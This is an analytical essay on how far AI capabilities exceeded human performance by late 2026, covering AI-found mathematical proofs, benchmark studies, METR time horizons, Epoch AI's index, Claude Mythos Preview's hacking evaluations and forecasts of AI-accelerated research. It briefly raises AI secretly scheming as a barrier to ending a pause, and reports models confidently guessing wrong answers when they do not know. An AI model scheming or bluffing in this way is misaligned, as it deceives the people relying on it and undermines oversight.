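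Narayanan would regulate AI self-improvement that runs without people, which he considers a more important and practical target than the size of training runs or superintelligence as such. OpenAI has said that companies should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until they can do it safely. Such a rule would leave most development alone, but it would still be a conditional ban on one kind of research. Regulators would have to decide how much human involvement is enough, and a company could keep a person in the process who approved everything without understanding it.

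President Trump's argument that whoever wins superintelligence wins is mainly about rivals, and it gives no reason to reject a pause that rivals also observed.

Decker objects that a pause until alignment is solved would never end, because nobody can prove that an AI is not secretly scheming. People would need other AI systems to check its code, and would then have to check those systems too. He compares this to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's imaginary visitor to an unknown island, who hears people say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs by. The visitor can never prove that the word means "rabbit", because other translations also fit, yet people learn to communicate well enough. This comparison undercuts his objection, because a government could likewise end a pause when the evidence for alignment was good enough, without waiting for proof.

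## In how many domains AI already exceeds human performance

Supporters of an immediate halt start from the premise that AI is quickly passing human level. Some proposals also set their limits by comparing AI with people. Plan A would hold AI at the level of top human experts for years, while the Sanders–Casar bill would ban AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. How close today's models are to such limits depends on what it means to outperform people. It can mean any of four things:

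1. AI does a task better than a typical professional.
2. AI does a task better than the top experts.
3. AI scores higher than people on a test.
4. AI does a whole job better than the people who hold it.

A model can beat top experts on a test and still be unable to do an average professional's job, even though beating experts sounds like the most demanding of these standards. On a test, somebody has already chosen and worded the questions, which usually have known answers. People at work also have to find out what the question is and deal with the consequences of their mistakes.

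### Mathematics

AI has solved mathematical problems that the best experts had failed to solve for decades. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that they have solutions in a generalized sense, but nobody could determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model proved that such a flow does not always stay smooth. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can form a narrowing vortex whose speed grows without limit within a finite time.

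OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on September 1 the company's researchers set groups of AI agents to work on several famous problems. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The researchers moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them that solution, and used OpenAI's coding tool to collect and pass on each group's most useful ideas. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company put the cost in the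 "millions of dollars".

The agents outdid the top experts at finding a proof, but people picked the problem, moved resources to it when it looked promising, and arranged for the groups to share ideas. Those tasks would make up a good part of a research leader's job at a university.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the spacing of the prime numbers and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but the proof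 is too long for anyone to read, so they still have to work out an explanation that a person can follow.

A list of famous successes omits the failures, so it can't show how often AI succeeds. OpenAI's release of October 6 comes closer to giving a success rate. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 papers in 372 groups of results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. The full solutions therefore number about 234, or 6% of the problems. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired fourteen others.

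Six percent is a strong result because mathematicians had not solved any of these problems, and solving a handful of the better ones would make a mathematician's career. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most of the others were general proofs.

The results were also cheap to produce. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000.

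### Theoretical computer science

Theoretical computer scientists write proofs about what computers can and cannot do efficiently, so Lean can check their work too. In August 2026 an internal version of Astra produced ten results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists coding theory, arithmetic circuit complexity and lattice cryptography among the fields they cover.

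Larger results followed. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that mathematicians calculate from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, they are

determinant = *ad* − *bc*, permanent = *ad* + *bc*.

For a larger grid, the determinant and the permanent both add up every product that takes one number from each row and each column, but the determinant gives half of those products a minus sign. A grid with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The minus signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can find the determinant in a few thousand steps. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the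 size of the grid. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this, "for now", the field's most important result of the year.

A month earlier, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as finding exact solutions to some of the hardest problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof's construction is completely new, according to Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

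At least for this proof, that answers the common suspicion that models only recombine what people have written. Other results were less inventive. One of the October papers proved that the zeta function, whose zeros determine how the primes are spaced, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had previously ruled them out in only a sliver. Leech and colleagues call the result unprecedented, but according to the paper, its contribution was to make two existing methods compatible.

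### Theoretical physics

AI has made no breakthrough of this kind in theoretical physics, though it has become very good at the calculations. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for their hardest unpublished problems with definite answers and received 50, in areas from fluid flow to quantum gravity.

Many of the problems adapt a published calculation. One requires redoing a calculation about five-dimensional black holes for four dimensions. An author of the original paper needed about a day, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before modern AI agents, the few other people able to do it would have needed several days.

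Five agents attempted the problems. They could search the web and run code but got no hints. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, solved 49 at an average cost of $2.33. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, solved 46. Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and two open-weight Chinese models solved 27 and 21.

No physicist took the same test, so the human baseline consists of the contributors' own solutions and their estimates of how long experts would take. In several cases, Chandra and colleagues first marked Astra wrong, then found that the mistake was in the expert's solution. Astra attempted the 50 problems only once, and its 49 correct answers would be consistent with a true success rate as low as about 89%. Even so, it is reasonable to conclude that Astra calculates about as well as specialists do in their own areas, and no specialist could attempt more than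 a fraction of the set.

None of the agents solved the problem of finding an equation that produces a given curve. Its wording was slightly loose, but Chandra and colleagues kept the problem because researchers often have to work from imprecise data and relax a few rules to find the underlying physics.

Most of a physicist's job is building a theory, asking a good question about it, and turning that question into a solvable problem, all before there is anything to calculate. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, AI agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original one proves too hard. When asked for new problems, the agents dwell on details that a person would find dull. Chandra and colleagues could not quantify these weaknesses and accept that other researchers may have had different experiences.

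### Medical diagnosis

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The system uses several AI agents to simulate a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. 박's *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026) reports that the system also weighs what each test is likely to reveal against its cost.

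Microsoft tested doctors and an AI system, MAI-DxO, on step-by-step simulations of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of them. The doctors were right in 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet search. On more ordinary cases from an American emergency department's records, the system was right 80% of the time and doctors 47%.

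The doctors were general practitioners and general internists. As IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out, hospitals normally send cases as hard as the journal's to specialists or a team, and the study included no specialists. MAI-DxO did better than typical doctors on a test, and the emergency cases are better evidence of this than the journal's because generalists do see such patients. Nobody knows how it would have done against a panel of experts.

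The system would probably do better with newer models. Its best scores came from versions built on OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, both older than Astra, and IT之家 reports that most of its gains came from improvements in the underlying models.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would fare better. The journal's cases also all involve a disease notable enough to publish, whereas general practitioners spend much of their time recognizing that nothing serious is wrong. The study with real patients that Microsoft has started at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston should be much more informative.

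### Contests, office work and driving

AI systems have beaten or tied the world's best contestants in programming and mathematics competitions. At the 2025 finals of the ICPC, the leading programming contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. Systems from two Chinese companies scored 100% on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, as did seven of the 666 human contestants. However, the human competitors in both contests were students, and each problem came with a complete statement.

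OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests AI models on tasks similar to office work. Professionals in 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, supplied tasks from their own work, such as writing a legal brief. Other experts then compared an AI model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. In the first round in September 2025, the best model did at least as well as the professional in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in about 71%.

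Those results are already a year old, and current models are much stronger. The results support the claim that AI does better than a typical professional on a test. But the test leaves out much of office work, such as calling a client to find out what they really want, because each task comes with instructions and the necessary files.

Of the domains where AI outperforms people, driving comes closest to being a whole job. Waymo found that its driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in comparable driving, based on more than 270 million miles through June 2026. This is better evidence of practical ability than a benchmark score because it comes from real trips. But the human drivers included tired and drunk ones, so the cars may not be safer than a careful professional.

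The cars also do some parts of the job badly. In November, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, which few taxi drivers would have tried.

Waymo's cars add a domain to the list without telling anyone much about frontier models, since companies develop driving systems for that one purpose.

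### Where the results are weaker

General-purpose models are still unreliable at controlling a robot. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

GPT-6.2 Astra often guesses when it does not know something. On the AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge in November, it gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, instead of admitting that it did not know. The rate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 50%. A doctor or lawyer who guessed like this would be dangerous however much they knew, because clients rely on professionals to say when a question is beyond them. But the rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was only 4%, so guessing seems to depend on how a company trains its model and not on a fixed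 limit of the technology.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI makes beginners better at laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models in a real laboratory, and the help made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. The result shows only that advice from mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent experimenters, though people sometimes cite it as proof that AI is weak at biology.

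Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match either. With a 180% increase, programmers did more than twice as much coding per release as before. This supports Narayanan's argument that software teams still depend on people.

These weak results and the strong ones come from different models. An unreleased model more capable than Astra solved Navier–Stokes, while the novices in the biology trial had access to models from more than a year earlier. Treating both results as current makes AI's abilities look more uneven than they are, so the table gives a date for each system.

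| Field | System and date | Human baseline | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Navier–Stokes | Unreleased OpenAI model, September 2026 | About 90 years of attempts | Proof in 88 hours | Better than top experts at finding proofs |
| Mathematics, open problems | Unreleased OpenAI model, October 2026 | No earlier solution | Results on 372 of about 4,000 | Better than top experts at finding proofs |
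| Theoretical computer science | Anthropic and OpenAI models, October and November 2026 | No earlier proof | Unique Games Conjecture and VP ≠ VNP proved | Better than top experts at finding proofs |
| Theoretical physics | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Specialists' own solutions | 49 of 50 problems | About equal to top experts, on a test |
| Diagnosis, hard cases | MAI-DxO, with models from 2025 and 2026 | Generalists with references, 36% | 83% | Better than typical doctors, on a test |
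| Diagnosis, emergency cases | MAI-DxO, with models from 2025 and 2026 | Generalists, 47% | 80% | Better than typical doctors, on a test |
| Programming contest | OpenAI system, 2025 | Best student team, 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 | Better than top students, on a test |
| Office tasks | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Experienced professionals | As good or better in about 71% of comparisons | Better than typical professionals, on a test |
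| Driving | Waymo, through June 2026 | Ordinary drivers | 82% fewer injury crashes | Better than typical drivers at most of a real job |
| Robot control | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | None | 61 of 100 attempts | None |
| Admitting ignorance | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | None | Guessed on 59% of questions it could not answer correctly | None |
| Help with laboratory biology | Models from mid-2025 | Novices without AI | No significant difference | None |
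| Software production | AI coding tools, study from 2026 | Programmers' output without the tools | Coding up to 180% higher, releases 30% higher | None for the whole job |

### Why AI is much better at some things than others

AI is strongest where a computer can check whether an answer is right. In mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning can use a program to grade millions of attempts without human review. No such program exists for grading good taste in physics problems. OpenAI researchers who worked on a model for the Mathematical Olympiad made a related point to Scientific American, saying that the tasks for AGI would be more loosely specified and harder to judge.

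A checker also helps after training. Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has only a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and five thousand give more than 99%. The company can publish the success if it has a proof checker to tell it which of the five thousand answers is correct. Real agents' attempts are not independent, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, but being able to check many attempts helps explain why spending more on computing has worked so well in mathematics.

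Training data matter too. Chandra and colleagues reran their test without web access, and GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems. One of those problems used notation that a person could not have understood without looking up the paper it came from. The researchers infer that the leading models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. Physicists write down much of what they know, but laboratory technicians learn much of their craft by watching and practicing, and far less of it ends up in text that a company can train on. This may partly explain why models are better at helping with calculations than with experiments.

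Long tasks give a model more opportunities to go wrong. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on physics research from start to finish, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting averaged 108 steps and 1.7 hours per task. One run in twenty took 335 steps or more. An agent that got each step right 99% of the time and never corrected a mistake would complete 108 steps without an error about a third of the time, and 335 steps only 3% of the time. The average run cost $27, more than ten times as much as one of Chandra and colleagues' problems.

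In Naam's comparison, models could handle only much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks implied. Length alone cannot be the obstacle, since the Navier–Stokes agents worked for 88 hours. But on their problem, agents can find and fix an error at any point by rechecking the argument. An agent that misunderstands what a customer wants may continue for hours with no sign of its mistake, which may help explain the gap.

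### What "across many domains" can mean today

Judged by test results, AI already exceeds typical professionals across many domains, including large parts of medicine and office work. The evidence that it solves problems top experts could not is narrower, coming mainly from mathematics and theoretical computer science, which are closely related and both have checkable proofs. Counting number theory, geometry and complexity theory as separate domains would therefore overstate the breadth of AI's abilities. None of these studies shows AI doing a whole job better than the people who hold it, although city driving comes close.

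Lawmakers would have to choose among these meanings. AI could meet Sanders and Casar's earlier definition by only matching people across many tasks, so GPT-6 Astra might already qualify if a court accepted test scores as proof. No existing model would qualify if the court required it to do whole jobs. The usual definition of superintelligence concerns cognitive tasks, so a model's ability to control robots would not matter, but its failure to detect gaps in its own knowledge probably would.

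The number of domains is also a poor measure of danger. A model that was very good at hacking could do enormous damage even if it failed at most jobs. A model that surpassed people only at AI research could build successors that surpassed them at everything else, so governments that waited for AI to lead in most fields might act only after it had surpassed people in the most important one.

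## Whether capabilities advance in jumps or along a trend

A government that waits for AI to reach some level of ability needs to know how much notice it will get. Officials can estimate when AI will reach that level if capabilities follow a steady trend, but if capabilities advance in jumps, a dangerous model may arrive months before anyone expected it.

Analysts measure a jump by dividing the surprise by the trend's usual pace:

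jump in months = (observed score − trend score) / trend's gain per month.

A model that scores 10 points above a trend rising 1.5 points a month is 10 / 1.5 = 6.7 months ahead.

An estimate of how many months a model is ahead of the trend depends heavily on the trend's slope, because a steeper slope raises the predicted score and also the monthly rate by which the surplus is divided. Suppose a model scored 28 points more than the best model of a year earlier. A trend of 1.5 points a month would have predicted 18 of those points, leaving a surplus of 10 and putting the model about 6.7 months ahead. A trend of 2 points a month would have predicted 24, leaving a surplus of 4 and putting the model only 2 months ahead.

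A single measurement also can't distinguish a one-off gain from faster progress. If progress runs at *k* times its old rate for *t* months, the newest model ends up (*k* − 1) × *t* months ahead of the old trend, even if no single model was a surprise. The two can be told apart by measuring later models, because the lead in months stays about the same after a one-off gain but keeps growing if progress remains faster.

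### METR's time horizons

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a program can grade, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

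chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *β* controls how quickly success falls off on longer tasks, and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half.

A two-hour horizon therefore means the model has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours. The two hours are the person's working time, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The people METR times start each task without prior context, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project.

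The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated the trend again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times, from which the yearly growth follows:

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
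|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

On both sets of tasks, horizons have grown much faster in recent years. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January figures, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of companies' compute. That has not clearly happened. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on November 20 and added that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new test includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

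Part of the speedup may come from the time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes, so its successors passed through this easy range just when growth seemed to accelerate. But growth stayed fast beyond it. Between February and November 2025, the leading horizon rose from 60 minutes with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5, doubling about every 113 days.

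Time horizons are much less useful for detecting a jump by a single model. The size of such a jump in months is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(measured horizon / trend horizon). Claude Opus 4.6 appeared two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about 12 hours. A trend that passed through Opus 4.5 and doubled every 131 days would have reached 8 hours by then, so Opus 4.6 was about 2.5 months ahead. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon, which puts the model anywhere from 2.5 months behind the trend to 13 months ahead of it.

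The interval is so wide because few tasks were hard enough for the model, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest ones. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Even for older models, changing the tasks can look like a jump in capability. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, equal to nearly three months of progress, though the model was the same.

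The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would shift them together for old and new models.

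### Epoch AI's capabilities index

The research group Epoch AI avoids depending on one set of tasks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Companies rarely run all their models on the same tests, so the method relies on overlaps. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their results on B connect all three. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the underlying model, in which each AI model has a capability *C* and each test has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*:

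expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores together. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian version, which gives better-justified margins of error. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this version also allows direct comparisons between models.

The highest index score in November 2026 was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that this is above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. One score above the trend can't show whether the slope has changed. METR has better evidence from Anthropic's own version of the index, on which Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. When models from all developers are included, the figure is 1.4 times.

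After a year at those rates, the newest models are 10.8 and 4.8 months ahead of the old trend. Both measures show faster growth than a few years ago, but the change appears at different times in each, and neither shows that it happened in a single leap. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as before, which also suggests a change of pace.

These measures reflect performance only on the tasks they test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Similarly, in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

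### Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability

The best-documented jump is in hacking. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, describing a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, and gave access only to selected organizations. Skeptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the public evidence on both finding and exploiting flaws.

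To measure how well models exploit security flaws, the group combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and drew a straight trend line from early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The skeptics had some basis for their view. Some of them had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, but the version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. Models also already scored close to the maximum on many of the tests, so a better model could not score much higher. The difference became clear on newer, harder tests. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran simulated attacks in which Mythos Preview completed one network takeover in 3 of 10 attempts. No other model had completed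 it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* nevertheless describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

The evidence on finding flaws is much weaker. At 21 major organizations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain probably came from fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter.

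Whether this was a break in the trend depends on what a forecaster knew. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that it was not, given the model's larger size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to build larger models was itself a kind of break. Someone inside Anthropic who knew how big the model would be might have predicted much of the gain. Outsiders were less able to do so, and even size is an unreliable predictor. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found that several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps.

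### How tests create and hide jumps

Researchers had argued over sudden gains before. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, described "emergent abilities", meaning abilities at tasks on which small language models did little better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. The next year, Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued that many of these leaps came from all-or-nothing scoring.

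Suppose a model must give a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 80% of the time, independently, it solves about 11% of the problems (0.8¹⁰). At 90% it solves 35%, and at 98% it solves 82%. Its score rises sharply even though its accuracy on each digit improves gradually. Partial credit for each correct digit would show steady progress.

All-or-nothing scoring explains some jumps in scores, but it doesn't make them harmless. An exploit that almost works does no damage, so this may be the right way to score hacking. The scoring method also can't explain all of Mythos Preview's gain. ExploitGym, one of the tests behind the seven-month figure, gives credit only for complete success, but ExploitBench, another of those tests, has sixteen levels of partial credit. Mythos Preview improved greatly on both.

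Saturated tests can hide progress and then make it look sudden. Several generations of models may score near the maximum before a harder test replaces the old one and shows their accumulated improvement all at once.

Delayed releases have a similar effect. Public charts usually place a model at its release date, so a company that holds back a strong model for six months creates a flat stretch followed by a jump, even if its research advanced steadily. The gap between unreleased and released models may be growing. The autumn's biggest mathematics results came from unreleased models, and Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse.

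### Gemini and self-improvement

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that on November 29, 2026, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap by its Gemini models. The article gives neither a score nor a trend, so this possible jump cannot be expressed in months of progress.

DeepMind's statement makes claims about both the size of the gain and its cause. Even a large, well-measured gain would not show that AI caused it, since a new Gemini model might also have benefited from more compute, better data or its human researchers' ideas. To isolate AI's contribution, DeepMind would have to estimate how much progress the same researchers would have made without it, for instance by giving only some teams access to its newest models and comparing the teams' results. Until DeepMind publishes an estimate like this, its statement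 is weak evidence of a jump and even weaker evidence of self-improvement.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic has defined its milestone more carefully, setting a threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains the threshold's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, capabilities must be improving, or the company must expect them to improve, at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the cause must plausibly be AI's automation of research rather than, say, faster growth in compute.

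The company's public statements have moved toward the threshold in stages. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, an unpublished version of that report was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two but said the true figure might be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, but agrees that their catastrophic risk was low.

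Anthropic then said in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Constantin writes that the company says it does meet the threshold, which is a stronger claim than the one in the filing. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

That study is the main outside evidence. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate of 1.9 from Anthropic's index has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate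 its recent growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the 1.4 misleading.

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. They are much less sure of their estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions, so they have to rely on METR's judgment about the cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the removed details could help other AI developers go faster, which is a sensible reason.

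If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and better algorithms, so their growth rates add up. Let *c* be the growth rate from compute and *s* the rate from algorithms. To double the total while compute grows as before, algorithms must improve *k* times as fast, where

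*c* + *k* × *s* = 2(*c* + *s*), so *k* = 2 + *c*/*s*.

*k* is 3 if algorithms and compute contribute equally, and 2.5 if algorithms contribute twice as much. Finding better algorithms also takes compute for experiments. If labor and that compute matter equally, the speedup in labor has to be the square of *k*, or roughly 6 to 9. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use them up faster, so Cotra settles on a very uncertain figure of about 10.

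Anthropic's employees informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which fits, but such reports have a poor record. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to estimate their own speedup. Thomas Kwa argues that a large increase in code need not mean an equal increase in research, though others at METR disagree with his analysis. If researchers did half their work without AI's help, research could at most double in speed, no matter how fast they wrote code. A tenfold speedup is possible only if no more than a tenth of the work still takes as long as before. METR's finding that models design poor evaluations makes that hard to believe, unless designing evaluations takes up very little of a researcher's time.

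### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

METR's study was the main reason the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts on November 10. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. METR's figures give about the same result, since 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9 is 1.72. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

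The group forecasts two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now expect this in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods produce different dates for the first milestone:

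| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup today | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to study) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in software speedup per point of Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
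| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speedup that employees report | Mid-2028 |

Several of these methods depend on Anthropic's data and could share the same error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If METR's figure for all developers is better, AI's contribution falls from 1.7 to about 1.3, which would have surprised the forecasters much less.

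Another weakness of the February date is that the group got it by discarding every simulation that did not match the new estimate, which left only futures that were very unlikely under its model. This is sound if the model was right and something improbable happened, but if the model is flawed, the remaining simulations may be no better a guide than the discarded ones. Lifland and colleagues say they have not worked out why their model was wrong.

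The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts before. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts only slightly but relied less on METR's time horizons. Nobody knew how long a time horizon would indicate automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would.

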